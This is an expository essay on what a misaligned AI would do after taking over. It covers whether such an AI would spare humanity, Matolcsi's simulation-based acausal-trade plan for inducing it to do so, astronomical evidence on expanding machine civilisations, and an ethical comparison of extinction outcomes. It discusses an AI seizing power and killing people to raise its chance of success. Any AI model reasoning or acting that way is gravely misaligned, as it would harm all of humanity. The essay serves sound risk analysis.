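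These estimates can also change without new evidence. One participant in the discussion of Soares's post first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, revised it to a third after a bit more thought, and lowered it to about 20% in a later edit. Precise-looking numbers in this debate summarise people's judgement and are most useful for finding out which assumption two people disagree about.

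An analysis in Scientific American is more sceptical that an AI could cause extinction, and concludes that none of the scenarios it studied could happen by accident. An AI would have to want everyone dead, gain control of systems such as nuclear weapons or chemical plants, get people to help while hiding its plans, and then keep running without them. This is a good reason to doubt that a weak AI would kill everyone by accident. It applies less after a takeover, when an AI may already control the machines and no longer need people. Waste heat from its industry could then make the planet uninhabitable even if the AI didn't intend that.

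### How much "a little" concern is worth

By Ord's count, the reachable universe contains 20 billion galaxies, so even a billionth of it is 20 galaxies. An AI might care about humans and still prefer to have those galaxies.

The reader who put the chance of concern at 10 to 15% described an AI that cares slightly about people. It counts killing one person as −1 and each star it can use for its own purposes as +1,000, so killing all 8 billion people would be as bad as losing 8 million stars. The reader thought such an AI would accept a slower expansion to keep humans alive. But by Ord's figures, about three galaxies move out of reach every year. If each contains 100 billion stars, the AI would lose 8 million stars in about 14 minutes, so it would spare humanity only if doing so delayed its expansion by less than that.

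Greenblatt considers a different kind of concern, in which the AI would give up a fixed share of its resources, such as a billionth, however much it owned. At the rate galaxies are moving out of reach, a five-year delay would lose the AI a billionth of its resources.

People have both kinds of concern. Someone who enjoys a peach a hundred times as much as an apple buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. But Greenblatt points out that even people who try to do the most good overall would probably refuse to kill everyone on Earth in exchange for another galaxy. They think existing people have a claim on them that an apple doesn't have.

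The 85% in Greenblatt's estimate should therefore be read as the chance that the AI's concern for humans grows with its wealth, or that someone else offers it enough to spare them. It is not enough for the AI to prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, because many AIs might have that preference and still kill everyone to gain a few more stars.

### Haste and competition

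Greenblatt's main example of an AI that cares about humans, but not enough, is an impatient one. If waiting a month lost it much more than a millionth of everything it valued, a slight concern for humans would not make it wait. He adds that impatience would make a takeover less likely, because the AI would care less about gains years away and be more willing to accept a deal from humans that benefited it sooner.

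Christiano worries more about conflict between AIs, which he considers the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A delay of a few days makes almost no difference to an AI that controls everything, but when several AIs are fighting over the same territory, the first to move can take a much larger share. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm of solar collectors doubles about every six months, so an AI that started a month later than an equal rival would have about 11% less equipment than the rival at any time. If industry doubled every month, the later AI would have half as much as its rival.

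Soares expects one AI to win quickly, without a long struggle. Others in the same discussion think several AIs could coexist and agree to divide the resources, leaving humans out of the agreement. One of them compares this to European colonial powers, which fought each other constantly while conquering other peoples. But AIs that could reach such an agreement could also agree to wait a month so that none of them lost ground by sparing humans, provided some cared enough to ask and the others didn't mind.

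Another problem, Greenblatt notes, is that people and organisations almost never do a good job on something that matters to them only slightly and is unrelated to the rest of their work. He thinks an AI running a huge industrial project might do better. But an AI that intended to build shelters next month could still be too late if its factories overheated the planet this month.

If an AI cared about humans only enough to spend a billionth of its resources on them, that concern would also do little to protect them during the takeover. If killing a billion people raised the AI's chance of success from 98% to 99%, the gain would be millions of times larger than the most it would sacrifice for them. Greenblatt thinks the deaths could range from almost nobody to most of humanity. Human coups often kill few people, but their leaders usually want a population to rule, and an AI might not need one.

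### Trade with others who care

An AI that did not care about humans might still spare them if someone else would reward it for doing so. The reward might come, for example, from aliens the AI meets later, or from human civilisations in other versions of history that succeeded in aligning their AI. These potential benefactors are far away or may not exist.

#### Rewards from a simulation

The most detailed proposal comes from David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He proposes that if humans somewhere align their AI and settle much of the universe, they should run many simulations of worlds like ours at the moment an AI takes over. If the AI in a simulation permanently commits to leaving humans alone, the people running it reveal themselves and give the AI ten real planets. If it harms the humans, they stop it, and the most it can expect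 is a computer to run on.

A real AI that had just taken over Earth would have to consider whether it was in one of these simulations. Let *s* be the chance that it is. Sparing Earth loses the AI one planet if the world is real and gains it ten if the world is simulated, so it should spare Earth when

10*s* > 1 − *s*

which is true when *s* is more than 1/11, or about 9%. The people running the simulations could make this easier to satisfy by running more of them or by offering more planets.

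The arrangement is an example of acausal trade, in which two parties that can't communicate each keep their side of a bargain because they can predict how the other reasons. Matolcsi intends the payments to be real, so he is not trying to trick the AI. He also hopes an AI will read his essay and take it as evidence that some humans would carry out the plan.

An AI that spared humans might give up more than one planet, because sparing them could also delay its expansion. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose it at most one hundred-millionth of the resources within reach, even if aliens were expanding towards Earth. He thinks enough people would contribute to raise one ten-millionth of humanity's future resources, which would more than cover the loss.

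#### Whether the payment would arrive

Soares objects that the other human civilisations may be too rare to offer the AI enough in return for sparing humans. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history splits into branches whenever a quantum event has more than one possible outcome. Soares suspects that humanity's success or failure is already almost settled, so very few branches starting from today would end differently from the rest. If success required 75 lucky events, each with even odds, only one branch in 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²², would contain survivors.

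The AI would discount any payment by that factor. The reachable universe has about 2 × 10²¹ stars if its 20 billion galaxies average 100 billion stars each. Even if the survivors offered all of them, the AI would value the offer at only about a twentieth of a star.

Matolcsi answers that the AI should consider all civilisations roughly like ours, not only those that branch off from our present. Some may have been far more careful with AI or had an easier problem. He finds it very hard to believe that their combined chance of success was astronomically low. This seems right if the AI considers distant civilisations relevant to its own situation, but nobody knows whether it would.

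The survivors would also have to want to give up some of their planets. Soares expects them to have better uses for those planets. Matolcsi replies that only a small minority need to care about rescuing people in other branches, and he promises to contribute himself. He admits that someone who only wanted to maximize well-being would reject the deal, since it gives up several planets to save one.

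His own list of ways the plan could fail includes an AI that doesn't take simulations seriously, and one whose goals are so cruel that no decent civilisation would give it planets. An AI might also doubt that the simulators were human. Many kinds of beings could have reasons to simulate Earth, and some might reward an AI for something other than sparing humans. The plan also wouldn't prevent violence during the takeover, when extra speed could be worth far more to the AI than ten planets.

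The plan works better for an AI with modest goals. An AI that wants only to survive has little use for Earth, while a simulator could switch it off. Matolcsi hopes such an AI might even hand power to a successor aligned with humans in return for a guarantee of its own survival.

#### Keeping humans for aliens

Even without simulations, an AI could keep humans alive in case it later met an alien civilisation that would trade something for them. Greenblatt considers it very likely that some powerful being somewhere cares about things like human survival, and notes that it might be enough for a tiny share of powerful beings to care.

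Soares's sceptical reader replies that they would have to care about humans in particular, enough to be sad that humans were gone even if they could create a trillion other happy beings with the same resources. The AI would also not need to keep anyone alive in the meantime, because it could scan people's brains, store the data and offer to sell it. Soares thinks this outcome is plausible, but that most people would call it death.

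### Animals, ecosystems and alien life

Most of the debate is about humans. The reasons for sparing them would protect other living things unevenly.

| Reason to spare | Humans | Other life on Earth | Life on other worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for humans in particular | Yes | Only what humans need or ask for | No |
| Respect for beings with wishes of their own | Yes | Perhaps some animals, but not forests or microbes | Only if it has wishes |
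| Payment from human survivors elsewhere | Yes | If they ask for it | If they ask for it |
| Payment from aliens | If they care about humans | If they care about it | More likely for life they know |
| Scientific curiosity | A few people or a record might do | Samples or a record might do | Samples or a record might do |

Some AIs would have no reason to spare humans or other life. Suppose an AI cares only about how matter is arranged at the end. It would compare a planet of forests with a planet of whatever it prefers, and give no weight to the forests having been there first. Greenblatt accepts that such an AI would kill humans and, for the same reason, take an inhabited alien planet, even if leaving the planet alone would use almost none of the AI's resources.

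Human morality usually gives some weight to who was there first. Most people would think it wrong to kill a family and replace them with a happier one. A commenter on Soares's post suggests that AI systems could learn a similar respect for boundaries from human culture. This respect would make them leave existing humans alone, though it would not make them want to create humans. It would apply equally to octopus people, and the commenter thinks it might cover animals too.

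Respect of this kind could protect whales but not coral reefs. It would cover alien microbes only if the AI valued life as such, and few of the arguments for kindness towards humans give it a reason to. The animal experiments are not encouraging, since all nine models in *HarvestBench* drove over wild animals more often than farm animals.

Trade could do somewhat more for Earth's wildlife. Matolcsi offers the full ten planets only if humans live freely on Earth, which would be difficult if the oceans were boiling. He offers ten more for improvements to Earth that its inhabitants accept. An AI trying to earn all twenty would probably have to preserve much of the biosphere, even though he offers nothing specifically for wildlife.

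An AI should lose less by sparing an inhabited planet elsewhere than by sparing Earth. It has to start its industry on Earth, and protecting humans would delay that start, which accounts for much of the loss. When its probes later reached an inhabited planet, they could use lifeless planets nearby without slowing down. An AI that cared too little to spare Earth might therefore still spare every other living planet, provided that its concern extended to alien life. Nobody knows how many such planets exist.

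### How humans have treated other species

Both sides cite human history. Humans became the dominant species on Earth without any general wish to harm the others, so how they have treated other species is some evidence of how powerful and mostly indifferent agents behave.

Bar-On and colleagues estimate that wild mammals contain about 7 million tonnes of carbon, compared with 60 million in humans and 100 million in livestock, so wild mammals make up only about 4% of all mammals by mass. Wild land mammals have about a seventh of the mass they had before people spread around the world and many of the largest species died out.

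People can quickly drive island species extinct. They first settled New Zealand around 1300, and within about two centuries all nine species of moa were extinct. Moa were flightless birds, and the largest weighed over 200 kilograms. Settlers killed them for food, but the rats that came with the settlers also killed smaller animals that nobody had meant to harm.

Humans' close relatives have not fared much better. About 170,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees remain in the wild. The western subspecies lost around 80% of its population and a fifth of its range between 1990 and 2014, as people hunted the animals and cleared forest for farms and mines. Very few of those people wanted chimpanzees to disappear, and many would have paid something to prevent it.

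Soares uses horses as an example of what happens to a species that stops being useful. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, when they did much of the transport and farm work. By 1960, after cars and tractors had replaced them, about 3 million were left. The number later rose because people like riding horses. Soares accepts that affection saved the remaining horses, and says that an AI that enjoyed having humans around would spare humans too. But a species can survive even if most of its members die without being replaced, so a similar outcome for humanity could still involve a very large loss.

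By 2024, however, governments had set aside about 17% of the world's land and 8% of its oceans as protected areas. This protection is often weak in practice, and many of these places were chosen partly because nobody wants to farm them. Even so, these shares are far larger than the billionth that Christiano and Greenblatt discuss. An AI with even a small part of humanity's interest in conservation could keep Earth intact.

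#### Where the comparison fails

Some differences between humans and AI favour survival. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* notes that most species people still drive to extinction are expensive or difficult to save. A poor farmer who stops clearing forest may lose a year's income, while a superintelligence would lose almost nothing by sparing humans and other life. The worst treatment of animals, in factory farms, happens because people benefit from it. An advanced AI would have no use for human meat or labour, so it would lack that reason to keep people in misery.

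Other differences make the human record look too hopeful as a guide to what an AI would do. Humans need insects to pollinate crops and forests to keep the climate stable, so part of what looks like restraint is self-interest. They also can't yet replace most living things with something they would like better. Soares points out that cow numbers might collapse if people learned to grow good beef in a laboratory. An AI that could operate without air, water or plants would have none of these reasons to spare other life.

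Humans ignore most species, including nearly all plankton and jellyfish, without wiping them out. An optimist might take this as evidence that a dominant AI would spare humans, but humans use only a tiny fraction of Earth's sunlight and have never tried to dismantle the planet. Jellyfish have survived partly because people lacked the means to use the whole ocean. If human industry had kept growing until its waste heat boiled the sea, the jellyfish would have died even if no one had thought about them.

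Another difference is whether conservation would begin in time. People cleared forests and killed large animals for thousands of years before they set up the first national parks, and enough wildlife remained for the parks to protect. An AI's industry might double in size every year or faster. If its interest in conservation took a decade to develop, Earth could be too hot for most animals before the AI acted.

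## Astronomical evidence: what an apparently empty sky shows

If machines could spread from Earth, machines from older planets could already have reached us. The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars, so if only one in a billion had produced an intelligent species, there would have been about 250 such species. Many would have had a long head start, because most stars that might support complex life are older than the Sun. Yet astronomers have found no sign of any of them. People call this puzzle the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

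The distances between stars do not easily explain why the sky appears empty. In *The Search for Technosignatures*, a review of possible signs of alien technology, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) calculate that a civilisation travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could have crossed the Milky Way 4,500 times since Earth formed.

Armstrong and Sandberg made the puzzle harder by including other galaxies. They ran their equations for outgoing probes backwards to count the galaxies from which probes could have reached us by now.

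| Departure | At 50% of light speed | At 80% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years ago | 263,000 galaxies | 1.03 million | 1.89 million |
| 2 billion years ago | 2.57 million | 9.63 million | 16.7 million |
| 5 billion years ago | 76.9 million | 245 million | 388 million |

These numbers depend on the same optimistic assumptions about engines as the estimates for the outward journey. The puzzle about our own galaxy remains without those assumptions, because even slow probes have had time to cross it.

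### Why AI does not easily explain the silence

Some step between lifeless matter and a civilisation that spreads through space may be almost impossible. The economist Robin Hanson named this obstacle the Great Filter. It could be behind us, for example at the origin of life, or still ahead.

The astronomer Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that the filter is AI. Military AI might start a nuclear war, or a superintelligence might release a deadly virus. Since AI is advancing much faster than space travel, Garrett expects the disaster to come before a civilisation has settled a second planet, so that civilisations typically last only 100 to 200 years after they start using radio. The number in the galaxy at any time is then

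number of civilisations ≈ (number that appear each year) × (years each one lasts)

With an optimistic rate of 0.01 a year, this gives one or two, which would explain why nobody has picked up a signal.

A superintelligence that killed its makers would still exist. Garrett accepts that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to space and might spread throughout the galaxy. AI can therefore explain the silence only if the machines also perish or don't spread. The proposal fits an AI that releases a virus and then stops working when the power fails, but not one that takes over and expands, since that AI would be much more noticeable than the quiet civilisation it replaced.

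The proposal also allows almost no exceptions. At Garrett's rate, about 50 million civilisations would have appeared in the Milky Way over the past 5 billion years. If each had a one in a million chance of producing an AI that expanded, about 50 such AIs would have done so. An even chance of there being none would require odds of about one in 70 million per civilisation. It seems more likely that Garrett's optimistic rate is wrong. If intelligence evolves as rarely as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated, the sky would be silent whatever AI systems tend to do.

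Another possibility is that AIs survive and choose not to expand. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, discusses Sergey Popov's proposal that civilisations will hand over their biggest decisions to rational AI, which will see no point in settling a galaxy for prestige or romance. Ivliev replies that what is rational depends on the goal, and that an AI might want backups in case of disaster. Popov's reasoning also doesn't apply to an AI with a goal like the paperclip maximiser's, because other stars would be useful to it.

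### How expanders would fill the universe

*Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2015) models expansion like the growth of bubbles in boiling water. In the model, expanding civilisations appear at random places and times, and each grows outwards at a steady speed until it meets another. Olson's examples of how an expansion might start include an accident with a self-improving AI that finds no reason to stop at the edge of its galaxy.

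The fraction of space that is still unoccupied at time *t* is

*g*(*t*) = exp[−∫ *f*(*t*′) *V*(*t*′, *t*) d*t*′]

where the integral runs from the beginning of the universe to *t*. Here *f*(*t*′) is the rate at which expanders appear at time *t*′ in each unit of volume, and *V*(*t*′, *t*) is the volume that one of them has filled by time *t*. The integral gives the average number of expanders that would have reached a randomly chosen place. Because they appear independently, the chance that none has arrived is e raised to minus that average.

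Olson and Ord later wrote the formula for the present day more simply:

*g* = e^(−*αv*³*s*)

The average number of expanders that we could see is *α*(1 − *v*³)*s*, where *α* sets how often expanders appear, *v* is their speed as a fraction of light speed, and *s* is a constant, about 1,268 if distances are in billions of light-years and times in billions of years. This counts expanders whose light has reached us but whose machines have not. Speed is cubed because it determines the radius of each bubble, and a bubble's volume is proportional to its radius cubed.

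If *α* is 0.001, then at the peak rate one expander would appear every billion years in a cube of space 10 billion light-years across.

| Speed of expansion (share of light speed) | Space still unoccupied | Average number we could see | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 1.3 | 28% |
| 50% | 85% | 1.1 | 33% |
| 90% | 40% | 0.3 | 71% |
| 99% | 29% | 0.04 | 96% |

In the bottom row, expanders have already taken most of the universe, but anyone living in the remaining space would almost certainly see an empty sky, because the machines arrive soon after the light that would reveal them. Places the machines have reached no longer produce civilisations like ours, so there are no such observers there to see them. Because of this selection effect, an empty sky is only weak evidence that expansion is impossible. It is stronger evidence against slow expanders, which would be visible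 for a long time before they arrived.

Olson (2018), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, ran 81 versions of the model with different expansion speeds, appearance rates and assumptions about how late humanity arrived. In nearly all of them, the nearest visible civilisation that has filled a galaxy is at least 250 million light-years away. When the expansion speed is 90% of light speed, the average number visible is below one however far astronomers look. These results assume that roughly a tenth of the civilisations that fill their own galaxy spread to others. *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (2018) considers those that stop at one galaxy, and estimates that at most about 100 would be visible.

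### Grabby aliens

Humans may have appeared surprisingly early. About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, some lasting 2,000 times as long. If intelligence requires several hard steps, it is far more likely to arise on planets with more time. With six hard steps, doubling the time available multiplies the chance by 2⁶, or 64. Most civilisations should then appear in the distant future, around small, long-lived stars.

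In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) explain our early arrival by proposing that civilisations like ours have a limited time in which to evolve. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it keeps expanding, visibly changes the space it controls and stops others like us from arising there. If grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, anyone who evolves in space no one controls has to do so before then.

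Their model has three unknowns, and they estimate each from something we can observe:

- the number of hard steps, from the timing of events in Earth's history, with a middle estimate of six;
- how often grabby civilisations appear, by treating the present as a typical time for one to start;
- their speed, from the fact that we don't see any, which points to more than half the speed of light.

On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and one that started from Earth would meet another in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

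Those numbers depend on the claim that humans are early. If violent flares or lost atmospheres make most planets of small stars uninhabitable, humans' apparent earliness needs much less explanation. Hanson and colleagues answer that this assumes advanced life can arise only by a path close to Earth's. Mills and colleagues raise a more basic challenge by questioning whether there were any hard steps, since extra time matters much less without them. The model shows that the sky could look empty even in a crowded universe, but it is far from establishing that ours is crowded.

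Hanson and colleagues also estimate how common quiet civilisations, meaning those that never expand, would have to be. There would need to be more than 10,000 of them for every grabby one before we should expect that even one other civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy. There would need to be more than 10 million before we should expect one that is active now, even if each lasts a million years. A civilisation that died together with its AI would be quiet, while an AI that outlived its makers and expanded would be grabby. So if the galaxy has had many civilisations, AIs that expand must be extremely rare.

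### What the silence implies about our own future

Olson and Ord used the bubble model to estimate *q*, the chance that a civilisation at humanity's stage goes on to expand across the universe. They combined the model with the self-indication assumption, a disputed principle that people should favour theories on which more observers are in their situation.

We are a young civilisation in a part of the universe that nobody has taken. There are more such civilisations if expansion is rare or slow, because more space stays open. Olson and Ord therefore divide the initial probability of each value of *q* by *q*, and that of each speed *v* by *v*³, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

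The effect can be very large. Someone who initially considered a 50% and a 1% chance of expanding equally likely would end up 98% confident that the chance is 1%. Someone undecided between top speeds of 10% and 90% of light speed would become 99.9% confident in the slower one.

If astronomers could be sure of detecting every expander in view and found none, the estimate of speed would return to its original value, because if slow expanders were as common as the argument requires, some should have been visible. But the estimate of *q* would stay low unless humanity actually began to expand.

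Olson and Ord conclude that humanity faces more danger than we would otherwise think, because the argument makes every obstacle that all civilisations face look harder to pass. But an AI that replaced humanity and spread through space would fill galaxies as humans might have, so it would count towards *q*. The argument therefore raises the probability of disasters confined to Earth, such as a nuclear war or an AI that destroys itself along with its makers, and lowers the probability of an AI that expands.

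It is hard to say how much weight this deserves. Olson and Ord acknowledge that there are reasons to be sceptical of both the self-indication assumption and its rivals. They also start from extreme uncertainty about how common civilisations are, spreading their initial probability over more than 100 powers of ten. They do offer a test. If engineers find that very fast spacecraft are practical, the prediction of low speeds will have failed and the pessimism about survival will lose its support.

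### What astronomers have searched for

A Dyson swarm would release its energy as infrared radiation, so astronomers look for stars and galaxies that are too bright in the infrared for the visible light they give off.

#### Stars

The largest recent search, Project Hephaistos, examined about 5 million stars within 1,000 light-years and picked out seven candidates. All are small red stars with extra infrared light that would fit swarms capturing about 7 to 17% of each star's light. A May 2026 review by Vidal and colleagues still listed all seven as deserving further study.

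Two months later, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, reported that the stars looked ordinary and showed no sign of being young, as stars with warm dust discs often are. They had no clear explanation for most of the extra infrared light. In a companion paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, used the James Webb Space Telescope to observe two of the seven stars. Each had a dusty galaxy almost directly behind it. The older telescope's images had been too blurred to separate each star from the galaxy behind it.

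The other five may have the same explanation. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) describes radio sources slightly to one side of three of them, an offset that background galaxies would produce. It also cites an estimate that dusty galaxies are common enough to account for all seven by chance.

The search covered only about 0.002% of the Milky Way's stars, and natural dust makes it hard to rule out swarms that capture a small share of a star's light.

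#### Galaxies

A civilisation that surrounded most of the stars in a galaxy would be much easier to find. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015) surveyed about 100,000 galaxies. None was turning more than 85% of its starlight into the kind of infrared the survey targeted, and only 50 were bright enough in infrared that the share could be above half. Dust around newborn stars can produce the same glow.

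Radio observations can help to distinguish galaxies full of Dyson swarms from galaxies that are forming many stars. Star-forming galaxies are bright in both infrared and radio, while a galaxy full of Dyson swarms should be bright in infrared without matching radio emission. Chen and Garrett (2021), in *Searching for Kardashev Type III civilisations from High q-Value Sources*, looked for this mismatch and ended up with four sources. Two were already well known, and they kept the other two as possible hosts of such civilisations. Vidal and colleagues report that galaxy-wide searches by several methods have produced no promising candidates.

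These results are good evidence that nobody has rebuilt most of the large galaxies near us. They are much weaker evidence about the rest of the universe, where Olson's model places the nearest expanders. At those distances, astronomers would be looking for a whole region of altered galaxies. Vidal and colleagues describe models in which such a region would typically be about a billion light-years away and cover 0.1 to 1% of the sky, so it would look at least ten times as wide as the Moon. Olson and Ord leave open how many such regions existing data should already have revealed.

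### Expansion that would be hard to see

Ivliev argues that advanced machines would probably expand quietly. He imagines 10-kilogram probes travelling at 1% of light speed. Launching one would take about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, which a square kilometre of solar collectors near Earth could gather within a day. The probes could cross the galaxy in about 10 million years. They would observe planets with life, store knowledge and serve as backups. They would use too little power for any infrared survey to detect them.

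Armstrong and Sandberg had described something similar. Astronomers would probably miss a single Dyson swarm in a distant galaxy, and a cautious civilisation could leave hidden "police probes" around other stars just to stop anyone else from using those stars.

If expansion is usually quiet, we can learn little from the infrared surveys about how often it happens. An absence of probes in our own solar system would be better evidence, but people have hardly looked for them. Ivliev takes their apparent absence to mean that no civilisation capable of such expansion arose near enough to reach us. Vidal and colleagues note that erosion and the movement of Earth's crust would probably have destroyed any artefact on Earth older than about 4 million years. The Moon and the asteroids would preserve one for longer, but nobody has searched them thoroughly.

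The AIs most likely to harm other worlds would also be the easiest to detect. A paperclip maximiser, for example, would treat unused starlight as wasted energy and try to capture it. The surveys are therefore evidence against insatiable AIs having taken over nearby galaxies, though they might miss very cold structures. They are only weak evidence against AIs with modest goals, which would also threaten fewer worlds.

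### Whether there is anyone to harm

None of these searches could detect a forest, an ocean full of microbes or a society with Bronze Age technology. Even a civilisation like ours would be hard to find. Garrett points out that radio leakage like Earth's would be extremely difficult to pick up from the nearest stars. The sky would look the same to us whether the Milky Way had millions of living planets or only one.

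How much life an AI from Earth could harm elsewhere depends on where the Great Filter is. If life almost never begins, there may be nobody else to harm. If life begins easily but rarely becomes intelligent, the galaxy could be full of living things that cannot defend themselves. An empty sky is equally compatible with both possibilities.

Hanson and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of how many quiet civilisations might arise in the region that an expanding one eventually fills. If 1,000 stay quiet for every one that expands, that region will have been home to about 1,000 quiet ones on average, though many might have died out long before the machines came. If the ratio is only two or three to one, there would be hardly any.

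### Whether others would take the space

Space might not stay empty after human extinction. If Hanson and colleagues are right, expanding alien civilizations would reach our region within a few billion years, whether or not anyone set out from Earth.

| What else is within reach | Who Earth's machines could harm | Who takes the space if they never leave |
|---|---|---|
| No other life | Nobody now alive beyond Earth | Nobody, unless another species from Earth does |
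| Life, but no expanders | Living things with little or no defence | Perhaps a civilisation that evolves later |
| Expanders in distant galaxies | Life in the space between, and perhaps the other expanders | The other expanders |
| Quiet probes already nearby | Anything the probes don't protect | The probes' owners, if they want it |

Other expanders would also limit how much an AI from Earth could take. It could take all of Ord's 20 billion reachable galaxies only if nobody else got there first. A territory of 100,000 to 30 million galaxies is between a few millionths and about a thousandth of that. This would still be immense, but the AI's expansion would mostly affect who controlled those galaxies, since others would probably have used them anyway.

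Whoever else fills the space might be no better than a misaligned AI from Earth. An expander that reached us could be a misaligned AI that had destroyed its makers, and the models don't distinguish it from a thriving civilisation. Whether it matters who fills the space depends on what they would do with it, which we can't learn from astronomy.

Possible rivals also strengthen an AI's defensive reason to expand. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that even a civilisation content to leave the universe alone might claim it before others could. An AI could not rule out rivals by observing the sky, because the fastest ones would be almost invisible until they arrived.

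## Ethical argument: how much worse an outcome that spreads beyond Earth would be

Losing a lifeless galaxy to machines is bad only if something better would have happened there. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom assumed that people would otherwise have settled it and lived good lives.

### Counting possible lives

Bostrom estimated how many lives the Virgo Supercluster, a large collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, could support. He assumed that an advanced civilisation would run human minds on computers powered by starlight. The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars, each star could power about 10⁴² computing operations a second, and a human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷. The number of minds that could exist at once is then

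10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10³⁸ possible lives. For people who doubt that a computer could run a mind, Bostrom also estimated that the supercluster would hold 10²³ biological humans at a time if 10 billion lived around each star.

The astronomer Ćirković (2002), in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance*, had already published a much higher estimate for the same supercluster. In an expanded version, *Forecast for the Next Eon*, he starts from the energy that its stars waste. A trillion stars like the Sun give off about 10⁴⁸ joules in a century. A computer as cold as empty space could use that to process about 5 × 10⁷⁰ bits. Ćirković assumed that a civilisation would capture a tenth of this and that a human being amounts to 10²³ bits:

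5 × 10⁷⁰ × 0.1 ÷ 10²³ = 5 × 10⁴⁶ lives per century

The last number in the division, 10²³ bits per life, is the weak one. Ćirković took it from the physicist Freeman Dyson, who had calculated the information corresponding to the heat a human body gives off in about one second, which he treated as a single moment of awareness. If a century-long life needs 10²³ bits for each of its 3 billion seconds, the estimate drops to about 2 × 10³⁷ lives, slightly below Bostrom's.

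Both papers were about delay. Bostrom put safety ahead of speed because a delay of ten million years would waste less than a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of losing everything. The term "astronomical waste" now usually means the loss from an expansion that never happens or goes badly.

Nobody knows whether future beings would want to create as many minds as possible. Ćirković assumed that advanced civilisations tend to do so, but called the assumption highly uncertain. Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold* explicitly assumes that a "human-life-equivalent" will remain a morally meaningful unit over such long periods. If future minds merge, copy themselves or live for a million years, it may not be clear what to count.

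### What expansion adds to extinction

Extinction from any cause would prevent the lives that humans might have lived in space, so Bostrom's estimate of how many such lives there could be is not by itself a reason to think AI is worse than other causes of extinction.

The AI's expansion makes a further difference, which has four parts:

further loss = what others would have done with the space + harm to life already there + suffering the AI creates − anything good the AI creates

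The first part includes any new intelligent species that would have evolved on Earth and any alien civilisation that would have settled the same galaxies. This part is zero if nobody else would ever have used those galaxies. The last part could be large enough to make the sum negative, in which case the expansion would be better than an empty universe.

Earth accounts for a very small share of possible future lives. Ten billion people living on Earth for another billion years would make 10¹⁷ lives, while Bostrom estimates 10³⁸ lives in space in a single century. However, the harm to Earth is easier to predict, because we know that its forests and whales exist.

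In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz write that expansion guided by human values would be better, according to nearly all moral views, than expansion by an AI with arbitrary values. That seems right, but it leaves open whether expansion by such an AI would be worse than no expansion at all.

### A comparison of the four outcomes

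Suppose humanity's possible future in space is worth 100 points, and a universe that stays empty is worth 0. The probabilities below are only illustrative.

| Outcome | Assumptions | Long-term value |
|---|---|---|
| A disaster that humanity survives | 80% chance of a full recovery, otherwise the same as extinction | 83 |
| Extinction with no successor | 30% chance that another species or aliens settle the space, with a future worth 50 | 15 |
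| An AI takeover that stays on Earth | 20% chance that aliens settle the space, since the AI lets no new species develop a civilisation on Earth | 10 |
| An AI takeover followed by expansion | Nobody else gets the space; 10% chance that what the AI creates is worth 50, 5% chance that it is worth −100, otherwise 0 | 0 |

Extinction with no successor loses 85 points, and AI expansion loses 100. On these assumptions, preventing a 1% chance of AI expansion does as much good as preventing a 1.18% chance of extinction with no successor. Knowing which danger is more likely or easier to prevent would therefore help someone choose between working on them much more than knowing which is worse.

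The survivable disaster loses only 17 points, but such disasters may be much more common. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that preventing them does about half as much long-term good as preventing extinction. They also worry that a civilisation rebuilt after a collapse might have worse values or develop AI less carefully.

Changing one assumption at a time shows how fragile the comparison is.

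| Changed assumption | Extinction with no successor | AI expansion | Which is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 0 | AI expansion, by 15 |
| Nobody else would settle the space | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Somebody else certainly would | 50 | 0 | AI expansion, by 50 |
| 50% chance that what the AI creates is worth 50 | 15 | 20 | Extinction, by 5 |
| The bad case is worth −1,000 | 15 | −45 | AI expansion, by 60 |

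AI expansion and extinction are equally bad when there is a 40% chance that what the AI creates is worth 50 points. The comparison depends most on the value assigned to the bad case, because what others might do with the space can add or remove only a limited number of points, while there is no obvious limit to how heavily someone could weigh extreme suffering. Two people who agree about every fact could therefore disagree about whether AI expansion is slightly worse than extinction or the worst thing that could happen.

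The comparison also assumes that humanity's own future would be good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future in which people like us take farmed and wild animals with them into space. Total welfare was positive when they weighted each creature by its number of neurons and negative when they used the square root of that number. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a common laboratory worm has 302, so one human counts for as much as 285 million worms under the first rule but only 17,000 under the second. The square root therefore gives much more weight to small wild animals, most of which die soon after birth.

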